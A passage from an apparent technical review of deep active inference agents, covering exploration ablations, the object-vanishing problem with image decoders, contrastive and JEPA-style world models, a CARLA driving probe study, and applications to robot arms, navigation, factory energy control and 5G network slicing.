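| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

The row without information terms is the most useful comparison, because that agent has the same model, planner and preferences as the full agent. On three of the tasks, it never reached the goal in the tenth episode, although random actions sometimes do. The goal lay beyond its 40-step horizon, so it had no reason to leave its starting point. On the cart-pole, random actions swing the pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. Both agents therefore came across the goal without looking for it, and the information terms made no difference.

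Neither version in the ablation adds random noise to its actions, so the agent has hardly any means of exploring without the information terms. The result therefore shows only that directed exploration works better than almost no exploration. The comparison with PETS and its bonus tests directed exploration against another kind, and there the full agent did better in 90% of seed-by-seed pairings on the pendulum and 88% on the acrobot. But PETS also plans 25 steps ahead instead of 40 and retrains after each episode instead of every 100 steps. Its networks were smaller than in its published version, to match the size of the new agent's.

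The mountain car result is weak. A car that passes the hilltop stays at the right-hand edge unless it drives back, so even an agent acting randomly spends 32% of its steps at the goal. The full agent spends 38% there, which is barely higher and varies widely between seeds. Its score fell from 66% in the second episode because its preference peaks on the slope just below the hilltop, where it tried to stop. Without the information terms, the agent reached the goal with five of ten seeds in the first episode, while its model was still random, and never reached it after the second. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that this task shows only that such an agent stops exploring once its model is accurate.

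After seeing the results, they also changed their measure from the number of successful seeds to the percentage of steps. They had planned to count successful seeds, but random actions count as a success in most acrobot episodes. By that count, the full agent succeeded with every seed on every task, while PETS with the bonus managed 3, 6, 9 and 3 out of 10. After ten more seeds on the mountain car and the acrobot, the difference was significant on the mountain car (20 of 20 against 10 of 20) but not on the acrobot (20 of 20 against 18 of 20). With the percentage of steps, the difference was significant on the acrobot but not on the mountain car. The pendulum result holds on both measures.

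The advantage shrank when the reward was dense, meaning that it guided the agent towards the goal from every state. The full agent then succeeded with 10 of 10 seeds on the pendulum and 9 of 10 on the cart-pole, compared with 6 and 7 for PETS without a bonus. Neither difference was significant.

The information-seeking term also did not keep the agent from settling into its task. By the tenth episode on the pendulum, the information terms added only about 0.03 nats per step, while the preference could make a difference of 6.9 nats. On all four tasks, the agent did at least as well at the end of 100-episode runs as in the tenth episode.

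### Will it work on larger problems?

Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept. Each observation contained only two to six numbers, and the agent received the reward function instead of learning it. They set the schedule for its periodic retraining by hand, and each retraining takes more computation as data accumulate. The agent also failed on the cart-pole with walls.

The balance between information and preference will probably not carry over to larger models either, because the information gain adds up over latent dimensions while the preference stays the same size. If φᵀSφ is 0.1, the expected gain per step is 0.14 nats with three latent dimensions and 14.3 nats with 300, about twice the 6.9 nats that separate the goal from everywhere else. The agent might then keep exploring long after finding the goal. This happened on a small scale in the cart-pole task, where only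 two of six seeds succeeded when the researchers made the preference ten times weaker.

The agent also counts some information more than once, because it adds up the gain at every step of a plan as if it learned nothing from the earlier steps. In the two-feature example, ten fast movements in a row would score 10 × 0.347 = 3.47 nats per dimension, but the agent would learn only ½ ln 11 = 1.20 nats, because the later movements repeat much of what the first few reveal. The researchers expect that scoring the whole trajectory jointly would make exploration more efficient.

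Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) raise a theoretical worry as well. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, they measure the regret of table-based agents, which is the reward these agents lose over time compared with one that knows the best behaviour, and prove that information gain fades too quickly to guide exploration. After n trials of an action, the gain shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the error in the action's estimated value shrinks as 1/√n. The last-layer formula has the same problem. Between 99 and 9,999 recorded transitions, the gain in the example falls a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005 nats, but the typical error in an estimated fifty-fifty success rate falls only tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005.

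An agent may therefore give up on a good action after a run of bad luck, because the action looks poor and its information gain has become too small to justify another try. For any fixed weight on the gain, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a task with four states and two actions in which a greedy agent permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1/24. Taking the square root of the gain and scaling it by the range of possible values prevents this. But if the reward stays the same, the corrected agent's guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that explores according to its uncertainty about the value of each action. The corrected gain has an advantage when someone keeps choosing new goals in response to the agent's data, because the gain does not depend on the goal.

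These worst cases arise from randomness, and the four control tasks have little of it. A pendulum, for example, responds to the same push in almost the same way every time. Running ten seeds on these tasks therefore can't rule out the problem in noisier ones.

### What could explain the opposite results?

The estimator is the most likely explanation. The main term in Champion and colleagues' agent discourages exploration by penalising surprising observations, whereas the one in Nuijten and de Vries's agent encourages it by rewarding unfamiliar actions, though both are called "information gain". Fountas and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because their agent's information terms led it to explore more of dSprites without reducing its reward. An information term therefore doesn't have to ruin an agent's performance on this kind of task.

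The task matters too, because dSprites requires little deliberate exploration. Random actions earned a total reward of about −7,000. Rewards for crossing the bottom edge average out to zero, so about 7,000 episodes must have ended without a crossing, which took 350,000 of the 500,000 steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the remaining 150,000 steps must include at least 3,000 crossings. An agent that finds the reward this often has little to gain from even a perfect information-seeking term, as on the cart-pole.

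The two agents were also uncertain about different things. The staged agent's term measures information gain about the latent state, but a single dSprites image already shows the shape and its position. The agent still has to learn what its actions do, which the term does not measure. Information gain about states may not even distinguish between plans. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) constructs a model in which every plan yields ½ ln 3 (0.549 nats) at each step, although different plans leave the agent certain about different things. The example needs exact tuning, but it shows that a correctly computed term can have no effect on which plan the agent chooses.

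Swapping the terms would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could put the divergence penalty into the gradient planner on the pendulum, and the last-layer gain into the staged agent's value network on dSprites, keeping everything else the same. If the estimator is the cause, the gradient planner should let the pendulum hang still, because a still pendulum is the easiest to predict, and the staged agent should stop always choosing "down". If the staged agent explores more but earns no extra reward, dSprites is too easy to show a benefit. The experiment would also need a reward-only agent that adds random noise to its actions, on a version of dSprites where random movements rarely reach the reward.

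## What goes wrong when the observations are images?

In the experiments where seeking information helped most, each observation consisted of only a few numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288, and most are irrelevant to the task. Training a variational autoencoder does not separate the relevant ones from the rest, because its reconstruction error weights every pixel equally.

### Small objects hardly affect the loss

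A 6 by 6 pixel object fills 36 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 0.9%. Suppose the image is greyscale, the object differs from the background by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the decoder is Gaussian with variance 1. Leaving the object out of the reconstruction adds 36 × 0.5² / 2 = 4.5 nats to the loss. An error of 0.05 in every background pixel, which a person would barely notice, adds 5.1 nats. Correcting the background therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the object does.

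Encoding the object also adds complexity to the free energy. The object can be in 59 × 59 = 3,481 positions, and if the prior treats them all as equally likely, a belief that singles out one adds ln 3,481, or 8.2 nats. That is more than the 4.5 nats saved, so free energy is lower if the latent state ignores the object. The transition model could reduce the complexity by predicting where the object will be, but only once the latent state contains it. With a decoder variance of 0.1, leaving the object out adds 45 nats, so free energy is lower if the latent state encodes it. But the background error now adds 51 nats, so a network of limited size may still use its capacity for the background.

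Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, call this failure "object vanishing". They found it in Dreamer, whose reconstructions of simulated robot tasks failed to show small or thin objects in the right place. Image generators still have this problem. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated aerial images, explains that tiny objects contribute little to the training loss and come out malformed, the wrong size or missing, even when the scene around them looks realistic. To fix this, it gives more weight to the places where the objects are. Doing this for an agent would require someone to know which objects matter and mark them in the training images.

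Elaborate backgrounds make the problem worse. *TaskSense* (2026) points out that reconstruction encourages a latent state to keep information from the whole image, even when it is irrelevant to control, which makes agents less robust to visual distractions. The method keeps the decoder but adds task relevance before encoding.

### Why a goal image is a poor guide

Even a perfect decoder leaves the agent with the problem of judging its predictions. Suppose the preference prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 around each pixel of a goal image, which shows the object from the last example in a particular place. These are the penalties for several predicted images, relative to a perfect match:

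| Predicted image | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|
| Object 1 pixel to the side of its goal | 1.5 |
| Object 3 pixels to the side | 4.5 |
| Object 6 pixels to the side | 9 |
| Object 30 pixels to the side | 9 |
| Object at its goal, but the whole image 0.1 brighter | 20.5 |

Once the object no longer overlaps its goal position, the penalty stops changing, so the agent can't tell whether it is moving closer. A slight change in lighting produces more than twice the penalty of having the object in completely the wrong place.

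Comparing pixels is also a poor way to measure how many actions remain to reach the goal. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) give the example of an agent in front of a closed door with its goal behind it. The agent is one action from the goal, but what it sees looks nothing like the goal image. They also used pixel comparison to score different poses of a simulated two-link arm against a goal pose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The goal pose scored 1.00, and a very different pose scored 0.98 because the arm covers so little of the image.

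### Replacing the decoder with a matching test

Mazzaglia and colleagues remove the decoder altogether. Their derivation starts from the free energy of a single observation and adds ln p(o), the log-probability of that observation in the data, which no network weight can change:

F + ln p(o) = KL[q(s|o) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s) − ln p(o)]

Here p(s) is the transition model's prediction. The last term, averaged over the data and with the best possible decoder, is the mutual information I between latent states and observations, which is the amount of information, in nats, that a state provides about its observation. Computing it exactly would require the decoder, but a network called a critic can estimate it by learning which image belongs to which state.

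The critic takes an image and a latent state and outputs a score f(o, s), which should be high if they belong together. For a state whose true observation is o₁, in a set of K images, the estimate is

I_NCE = E[f(o₁, s) − ln((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(oⱼ, s))]

NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation. Suppose there are four images. If the critic gives the right one a score of 3 and the others 0, the estimate is 3 − ln(23.09 / 4) = 1.25 nats. If it gives all four the same score, the estimate is zero. Replacing the mutual information with this estimate gives the contrastive free energy:

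F_NCE = KL[q(s|o) ‖ p(s)] − I_NCE

The encoder and the critic learn together, so the encoder has to keep the information the critic needs to identify the right image. The transition model still learns from the divergence.

I_NCE never exceeds the true mutual information, so Mazzaglia and colleagues describe F_NCE as an upper bound on free energy, and therefore on surprise. The bound holds only after one restores the constant that the derivation added. In the cheese box example, the complexity and the mutual information both average 0.275 nats, so a perfect critic gives a contrastive free energy of zero, while the ordinary free energy averages 0.688. Leaving out the constant doesn't affect training, but the loss no longer measures the agent's surprise.

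The estimate also can't exceed ln K. For the arm, each training batch held 30 sequences of 30 images, so the model had to distinguish each state's own image from 29 others in the same sequence and 870 in other sequences. This limits the estimate to ln 900, or 6.8 nats. Once a latent state can be used to pick out its image from these 900, storing more detail barely reduces the loss.

To choose actions, the agent asks how well each imagined state matches the goal image, compared with other images:

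G_NCE = −E[f(õ, s) − ln((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(oⱼ, s))] − H[q(a|s)]

where õ is the goal image and the last term is the entropy of the actions. The agent never has to draw the future. Like Millidge's 2019 agent, it trains a policy network along with a second network that predicts the long-run score.

Mazzaglia and colleagues average over preferred observations instead of predicted ones when they derive this score. They compare the second part of the score to minimising ambiguity, because that part favours states that are easy to tell apart from others. However, Nuijten and de Vries note that the objective has no information gain term.

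### Results with and without distracting backgrounds

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared four agents with similar networks and the same training routine. Two were versions of Dreamer and learned from rewards. The other two were active inference agents and received only a goal image. In each pair, one agent had a decoder and the other had a critic.

| | Grid world | Arm, plain background | Arm, distracting background |
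|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with decoder | Quickly earned high rewards | Succeeded | Failed |
| Dreamer with critic | Quickly earned high rewards | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Active inference with decoder | Average reward mostly below 0.4 | Failed in every run | Failed |
| Active inference with critic | Close to Dreamer | Succeeded, and was the fastest to do so | Succeeded |

In the grid world, the agent had to reach a green square in a corner, and the goal image showed the agent standing on it. The contrastive agent matched the Dreamer agents on a six-by-six grid. On an eight-by-eight grid, it performed nearly as well as they did and reached the goal twice as consistently as the active inference agent with a decoder.

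The arm had to touch a sphere with its tip. In the distracting version, the background came from one of four videos, and the colours and camera angle varied slightly. The contrastive agent succeeded even though the goal image still had the original blue background.

The comparison helps separate the two problems with pixels. Dreamer solved the plain arm tasks with a decoder, so learning by reconstruction can capture the arm's pose. The active inference agent with a decoder probably failed on those tasks because it compared pixels with the goal image, although Dreamer's training to predict rewards may also have helped its encoder. With the distracting background, Dreamer failed even though it received rewards. Its reconstructions showed many details of the background but got the arm's pose wrong. Testing an agent that learned with a decoder but compared goals in latent space would have separated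 the two problems more clearly.

The critic also needs only 15.4 million multiply-and-add operations, compared with 212.2 million for the decoder, and has 1.3 million parameters instead of 4.5 million. Training the contrastive agent took 16% less time than training Dreamer. The active inference agent with a decoder took more than three times as long to train as Dreamer, because it also decoded the images it imagined.

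Matching can favor the wrong states. In the grid world, the critic gave high scores to all four corners, since a corner without the green square looks much like one with it. This helps an agent that is far from its goal, but Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the goal may settle for the most similar state it knows. Someone also has to provide the goal image, which Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, consider impractical for robots whose goals vary. Their agent keeps its decoder and uses contrastive learning only to learn its preferences from a few demonstrations.

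Contrastive learning also doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the right information. It keeps whatever distinguishes the images in a batch, which could be a changing background, and it can ignore a small object that isn't needed to tell them apart. Okada and Taniguchi report that in Dreamer's original experiments, a contrastive loss performed significantly worse than the decoder. They got better results than Dreamer on five difficult robot tasks only after adding a linear transition model and random cropping of the images. The linear model, used only for the contrastive loss, kept consecutive states close together, and the cropping made the matching harder.

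The two kinds of loss may work best together. *Deep Active Inference with Reconstructive and Contrastive Learning* (Fujii and Murata, 2024) derives an upper bound on surprise with a parameter that sets the mix of the two losses. In two simulated environments, a mixture did better than either loss alone. *Real-World Robot Control Based on Contrastive Deep Active Inference With Demonstrations* (Fujii, Isomura and Murata, 2024) reports that a real robot using camera images reached towards objects with a success rate of about 96%, compared with at most about 71% for the baselines. The agent also learned from demonstrations, so the contrastive loss may not account for the whole difference.

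### What a model without a decoder cannot do

Without a decoder, the agent can't generate the observations it needs to calculate both ambiguity and the information gain about states. For example, *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* (Murata, 2026) estimates the information gain by decoding imagined states into images and passing those images back through the encoder.

A critic is a partial substitute. Its score approximates ln p(o|s) − ln p(o), so the agent could work out which of its stored images a state is likely to produce and estimate the ambiguity from those. But it could consider only images it has already seen, a serious restriction for an agent meant to explore.

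People also can no longer see what the agent imagines. A common workaround is to train a decoder afterwards, with the encoder's weights frozen, so that the pictures show what the latent states contain without changing it. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) did this for models trained to infer which action links two observations. The latent states kept only what the agent's actions could affect. When the agent could move a triangle but not turn it, the decoder drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the agent could also turn it, the triangle's orientation was sharp.

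However, these pictures can be misleading. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), the decoded images sometimes omitted distracting blocks or showed them in the wrong place. The researchers think the misplaced blocks were artifacts of the decoder.

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into a vector z, and a transition model learns to predict the next vector by minimising the squared error. This design needs neither a decoder nor a set of images to compare. But the squared error alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder outputs the same vector for everything, so designers add a term, called a regulariser, that keeps the vectors spread out.

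Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, ask when such a loss counts as a variational free energy. In their analysis, the regulariser replaces the entropy of the vectors, and the loss is guaranteed to bound surprise, up to a constant, if the regulariser never overestimates that entropy. VICReg, a common regulariser that uses only variances and covariances, can overestimate it. For example, VICReg gives the same value to a Gaussian and a uniform distribution of equal variance, although the uniform distribution has 0.18 nats less entropy per dimension. SIGReg avoids this by pushing the vectors towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

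If SIGReg succeeds, the squared distance between a predicted vector and the encoded goal image serves as the preference term. An ensemble can supply the information gain about the model's parameters, but Arnez and Gomez-Villa find that no current JEPA world model computes the information gain about states. Their results are purely theoretical and assume that the encoder adds a fixed amount of noise, which real encoders don't do. *VJEPA* (2026) adds explicit probabilities to the design, but describes the result as a model of beliefs, not a full active inference agent.

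Outside active inference, world models without decoders now compete with those with decoders. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports that a Dreamer-style agent without a decoder matched strong baselines on standard control tasks and outperformed them on tasks that require memory and navigation.

### A car that loses sight of the obstacle

Even when an encoder captures the right object, that object can still be missing from the agent's plans, because they consist of imagined states that the transition model predicts without new images. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about obstacles survives in these states. Their agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and uses a recurrent state-space model with a memory of 256 numbers and a random part of 64. It learned from 96,000 frames of expert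 driving. Each observation is a 64 × 64 colour image with four numbers, such as the speed and the car's distance from the lane centre. The agent plans 12 to 15 steps ahead with a version of the cross-entropy method.

The score for a plan adds up four parts:

- A preference for latent states like those in the expert driving.
- A bonus for disagreement among an ensemble of five transition networks, in place of information gain.
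- A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane.
- A penalty for staying in lane when there is an obstacle ahead.

The obstacle penalty uses coordinates taken directly from the simulator, which the researchers call privileged because the agent's camera doesn't supply them. With these coordinates, the car avoided all 28 stationary obstacles in 11 episodes on three routes, but this doesn't show that the agent had learned to recognise obstacles. The system also had five other hand-built aids, including reflex steering and ready-made manoeuvres. When the researchers removed all six aids, including the penalty, on one route, the car avoided none of nine obstacles, though it stayed closer to the lane centre.

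They then tried to make the agent avoid obstacles by sight. The original preference didn't help, because states with an obstacle were 24.6 nats more probable under it than states with a clear road. They reversed this order by subtracting a fraction of the log-probability under a second distribution, fitted to states with obstacles, but the car still didn't avoid them. Next, they added a small network and trained it on labels, alongside the world model, to detect obstacles from the latent state. This raised the preference for a clear road to 133 nats, but the car still failed to avoid obstacles.

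The small network also served as a probe to check what information a latent state contains. The researchers collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They applied the probe to the filtered state at the encounter, and then to the states the agent imagined from there using its planned actions. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the probe scores a random state with an obstacle higher than a random state without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

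| State | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step ahead | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps ahead | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps ahead | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps ahead | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The ensemble's disagreement did not reveal this. When used to detect obstacles, it had an AUC of 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after fifteen, no better than chance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the five networks forget obstacles in the same way. But the test is indirect, because it measures whether disagreement distinguishes obstacles from clear road, not whether it rises when the model forgets something.

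Kwon and colleagues call their work a case study because it covers one model trained from one random seed. They trained the probe only on filtered states, so it may do worse on imagined ones simply because they look different. They argue that a fixed difference would cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the AUC keeps falling. But nearly half of the total decline in the score difference occurs at the first step, and imagined states may become less like filtered ones as errors add up. The study also had no labels for what should be visible at each imagined step. If the imagined car had moved past the obstacle, a lower score would be correct.

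Objects also disappear from the predictions of other world models. In tests of video models, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) found that an object that went out of sight disappeared from the predictions within 0.8 seconds while the rest of the frame stayed visible, though a faint trace sometimes remained. In *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), a model of a robot arm predicted a movement in which the object in the gripper vanished partway through and reappeared only in the basket. Average error can hide such failures. *MEND* (2026) found that a small part of the predicted latent state accounts for a disproportionate share of the total error.

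### Encoder, transition model or planner?

A car that hits an obstacle may have an encoder that missed it, a transition model that forgot it or a planner that ignored it. Each fault needs its own test:

| Fault | Test | Evidence from the driving study |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misses the object | Train a probe on filtered states and try it on new images | AUC of 0.85, after training with obstacle labels |
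| The transition model forgets it | Train another probe on imagined states, and compare its results with filtered states from the same moments | AUC falls to 0.71, but with the probe for filtered states |
| The planner ignores it | Give the planner correct future states and leave its score and search unchanged | No separate test |

Training used labels to make the encoder's latent state represent obstacles, so the AUC of 0.85 does not show that reconstruction alone would have captured them.

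The planner may contribute more to the failure than the study suggests. The probe's AUC is still 0.71 after 15 steps, so the imagined states contain some information about obstacles. But the probe reads all 320 numbers in the state, while the preference covers only the 64 random ones, so the planner can't directly use anything held in the memory. The program also rescales each plan's preference score at every step relative to the other plans' scores. If none of the 500 plans it draws in a round includes a lane change, they all lead to the obstacle, and the planner has no better plan to choose, even with a perfect transition model.

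## Can these agents handle larger tasks and real machines?

An agent that predicts every step of every plan soon becomes too slow to control a machine in real time. Several groups have looked for ways to score fewer plans or predict fewer steps, and since 2025 they have tested these methods on a robot arm, a mobile robot, a simulated factory and a 5G network.

### What one decision costs

The cost of a decision starts with the number of candidate plans, multiplied by the number of refinement rounds and the number of steps in each plan. With 500 candidates, five rounds and 15 steps, the agent makes

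500 × 5 × 15 = 37,500

transition predictions before it acts once. That assumes a single simulated trajectory per plan. Averaging over 20 trajectories, to allow for chance, raises the number to 750,000.

Each prediction may also need other networks. The decoder in Mazzaglia and colleagues' comparison takes 212.2 million multiply-and-add operations per image, so decoding only the original 37,500 states would take about eight trillion operations. An agent needs more computation still if it estimates information gain by passing imagined images back through its encoder.

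A graphics card can process the 500 candidates in parallel, but the 15 steps and the five rounds have to run in order, because each prediction starts from the previous one and each round builds on the last. That makes at least 5 × 15 = 75 passes in sequence. If each takes a millisecond, a decision takes 75 milliseconds, which is too slow for a robot that needs a new decision every 50 milliseconds. The agent needs a shorter chain of predictions, since a larger graphics card helps little.

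### Planning in whole movements

Fujii and Murata shortened the chain for the ball-moving robot arm described earlier. In its world model, the deterministic parts of the slow and fast states each have a time constant τ. At every step, each part keeps a fraction 1 − 1/τ of its internal value and recomputes the rest. The slow state has a τ of 32, so about 20% of its initial value is left after 50 steps. The fast state has a τ of 4, so less than a millionth is left. The network can also retain information by learning to feed it back to itself, but the slow state is better suited to keeping information for a long time.

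Two more networks reduce the computation needed for planning. The action model compresses a sequence of 50 joint positions, about ten seconds of movement, into an abstract action. It first turns the sequence into a vector and picks the nearest of eight learned codes. It then picks one of eight further codes to approximate the difference between the vector and the first code. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 abstract actions, and a decoder can turn each back into joint positions. Ideally, an abstract action corresponds to a meaningful movement, such as taking a ball from the dish to the pan.

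The abstract world model predicts the slow state 50 steps later in one pass from the current state and an abstract action. It learns this from the ordinary world model, which simulates all 50 steps for each abstract action during training. To decide, the robot predicts the 64 outcomes, decodes them into images and calculates their expected free energy. The preference prior is a Gaussian around a goal image.

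Evaluating all 64 abstract actions took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the ordinary world model simulated them step by step. Both methods consider the same 64 candidates, so the thirtyfold speedup comes from avoiding 50 sequential predictions.

The robot had 50 time steps to complete each task. These are the success rates in percent, over 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid of the pot:

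| | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 61.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Without the abstract world model | 40.0 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 37.2 |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 |

A diffusion policy is a network that generates action sequences by gradually removing noise. This one also took the goal image as input, and it often failed to grasp the ball or put it down properly.

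Surprisingly, the abstract world model did better than the simulations it learned from. Fujii and Murata found more inconsistent predictions when the robot planned step by step. The abstract model may do better because it trains on the squared error over many simulations, which averages out the random errors of any single one.

The evidence for exploration is much thinner. The researchers put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid, so that the robot could not know whether the pot held a red ball. They then calculated the expected free energy of only two of the 64 abstract actions:

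| Precision of the preference | Moving the blue ball to its goal | Opening the lid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

Lower is better, so the robot moved the ball at the first setting and opened the lid at the second. By these figures, opening the lid yields only about 1.5 nats more information than moving the ball, and the choice switches at a precision of roughly 0.0015. The robot explored because the researchers had manually weakened its preference by a factor of a million. They did not test whether looking into the pot helps the robot complete a task.

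They also tried the agent on CALVIN, a public benchmark with a simulated robot arm and a desk. It succeeded in 37.5% of trials, against 34.8% for the diffusion policy, but results varied widely by task. The agent was far better at moving a slider (43.8% against 1.6%) and better with a drawer (93.8% against 68.3%). It never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6% of trials. The agent judges outcomes by comparing pixels, and a lamp may change too few of them to matter, as with the small objects discussed earlier.

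All these tasks need only one or a few movements. A longer task might need more levels, but each additional level has fewer examples to learn from. If each decision lasts as long as ten decisions at the level below, 5,000 time steps give the second level 500 examples and the third only 50. Nuijten and de Vries ran into this problem in preliminary tests with a hierarchy of their own agents, where a third level did not learn within 100 episodes.

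### Finding the way around a room

In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues at the same laboratory tested whether information gain helps a real robot. A small wheeled robot had to reach the place shown in a goal image. The room measured about 4.7 by 6.3 metres, and similar black chairs lined three of its walls, so a robot facing the chairs couldn't tell from one image where it was.

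The robot learned from 100 minutes of remote-controlled driving. A diffusion policy generates eight 64-step plans, and a world model with slow and fast states predicts what the camera would see under each. The agent compares these predictions with the goal image using a network trained to estimate the distance between two viewpoints, which avoids the problems of comparing pixels. It carries out the first half of the best plan and then plans again.

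| Success rate in percent | All 36 trials | Starting at the chairs | Starting with a distinctive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75 | 78 | 72 |
| Without information gain | 53 | 28 | 78 |
| FlowNav | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| NoMaD | 8 | 6 | 11 |

When the robot started out lost, it succeeded in 14 of 18 trials with information gain and 5 of 18 without it. Information gain made no difference when the robot could see where it was. The theory predicts this pattern, and the result comes from a physical robot using camera images. In one trial, the full agent turned away from the chairs to look at the rest of the room, while the version without information gain mostly stayed in place.

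However, the balance between exploring and pursuing the goal was partly set by hand. A fixed schedule raised the goal's weight from about 0.09 to 3 during a trial, so the robot explored first. The estimate of information gain is also crude. For the same turn on the spot, it averaged 13.3 in ambiguous places and only slightly less, 12.5, in distinctive ones.

FlowNav and NoMaD are navigation systems that other researchers had trained elsewhere. They received a map built from expert drives through the room, but nobody retrained their networks for that room. Their results therefore show how hard it is to move such a system to a new room, and are weak evidence about active inference.

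The choice of plans affected the success rate more than the choice of world model. Using an ordinary recurrent state-space model lowered the rate from 75% to 64%, while drawing plans from a Gaussian instead of the diffusion policy lowered it to 36%. The cross-entropy method, which scored 500 plans per decision, failed in all nine of its trials, although these started from distinctive views. The diffusion policy was trained on human driving, so it already excludes most senseless plans.

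Scoring even eight plans is slow. For each of the 64 steps in each plan, the program samples 25 possible observations, a total of 12,800 per decision, and has to decode each one into an image and encode it again. The robot needs about five seconds on a graphics card to choose its next 3.2 seconds of movement. It also depends on the room staying the same. When the researchers added stools, some in new colours, the robot succeeded in only 6 of 16 trials.

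### Predicting 300 steps at once

In a factory, the effects of a decision may not appear for hours. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) simulates a group of identical machines in a car plant. The agent switches machines on and off to save energy without losing production. Parts arrive, machines break down and repairs finish at random times, so a single observation is a poor measure of the agent's performance. The agent's preference prior therefore covers production and energy use over the past eight hours, which can include thousands of actions.

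Their transition model predicts the state 300 steps ahead in one pass. It can't take in 300 separate actions, because the agent has not chosen them yet. Instead it receives a description of the policy network that will choose them, and assumes that this network stays the same throughout. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The policy network runs the factory for 300 steps. The program stores the first observation, the description of the policy network and the last observation, and trains the model to predict the last from the other two.
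2. The model predicts the outcome of the current policy network, and the program calculates its expected free energy. Backpropagation then shows how to change the policy network's weights to lower it.

In use, the policy network picks each action directly, so the agent never has to compare plans. The program adjusts the network with one gradient step every 300 steps.

The table shows results for a simulated month, relative to leaving every machine on. The comparison is a deep Q-network (DQN) from an earlier study, with different weights on production in its reward. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

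| Percent | Production lost | Energy saved | Energy saved per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, setting 0.93 | 4.82 | 10.87 | 6.4 |
| DQN, setting 0.94 | 3.34 | 9.92 | 6.8 |
| Active inference | 2.59 | 12.49 | 10.2 |
| DQN, setting 0.95 | 1.27 | 7.00 | 5.8 |
| DQN, setting 0.97 | 1.20 | 7.72 | 6.6 |

The agent saved more energy than every DQN, but it lost about twice as much production as those with settings of 0.95 to 0.97. DQNs with settings of 0.98 and 0.99 lost only about half a percent of production, though they saved less than 3% of the energy. A plant that can't accept a 2.6% loss of output might choose one of these. For the simulated month, Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues picked the agent's best-performing instance from several test runs, which probably overstates its performance. They did not run the agent without the information terms, so the gain may come entirely from the long prediction.

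Jumping ahead also has drawbacks. The agent has to act for 300 steps to obtain one training example, and the model can't predict a problem that arises and disappears within those steps, except through its effect on the final observation. The description of the policy network is also approximate. It consists of the current observation, the values of the first hidden layer and the output, so two networks that respond alike now but differently later can have very similar descriptions.

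### A network controller that displays its beliefs

A mobile network has to divide its radio capacity among users with different needs. Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026), in *BRAIN*, built an agent that does this on a private 5G test network with real radio equipment. It manages three "slices" of the network, one for fast data, one for messages that must arrive quickly and one for simple sensors. Roughly every 20 milliseconds, it sets each slice's share of the capacity and the rule for serving that slice's users. It scores each action by the predicted result one step ahead, which avoids the computation that long plans require.

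Basaran and colleagues compared BRAIN with a hand-tuned rule and five reinforcement learning methods, including DQN and soft actor-critic. BRAIN learned in fewer episodes and did best on all three slices, though only by a modest margin for the sensors. When traffic suddenly surged, all the learning agents met their service targets less often, but BRAIN's performance fell least and recovered fastest. They reported a robustness advantage of up to 28.3%.

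The test was small, with one radio cell and two user devices. None of the other methods had a world model. Their reward was a weighted sum of data rate, queue length and deliveries. The surge test instead counted how often all slices met their targets, which is closer to what BRAIN's preference prior describes. BRAIN's advantage may therefore come partly from how each agent was given its goal.

Basaran and colleagues also describe BRAIN as explainable, because an operator can view two charts while it runs. One is a heat map of the agent's belief about whether demand on each slice is low, medium or high. The other splits the score of the chosen action into preference and information gain. The agent uses these same beliefs and scores to make its decision, which is an advantage over methods that construct explanations for an already trained neural network. If the agent gave a slice more capacity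 because it believed demand was high, the operator can check whether demand really was high.

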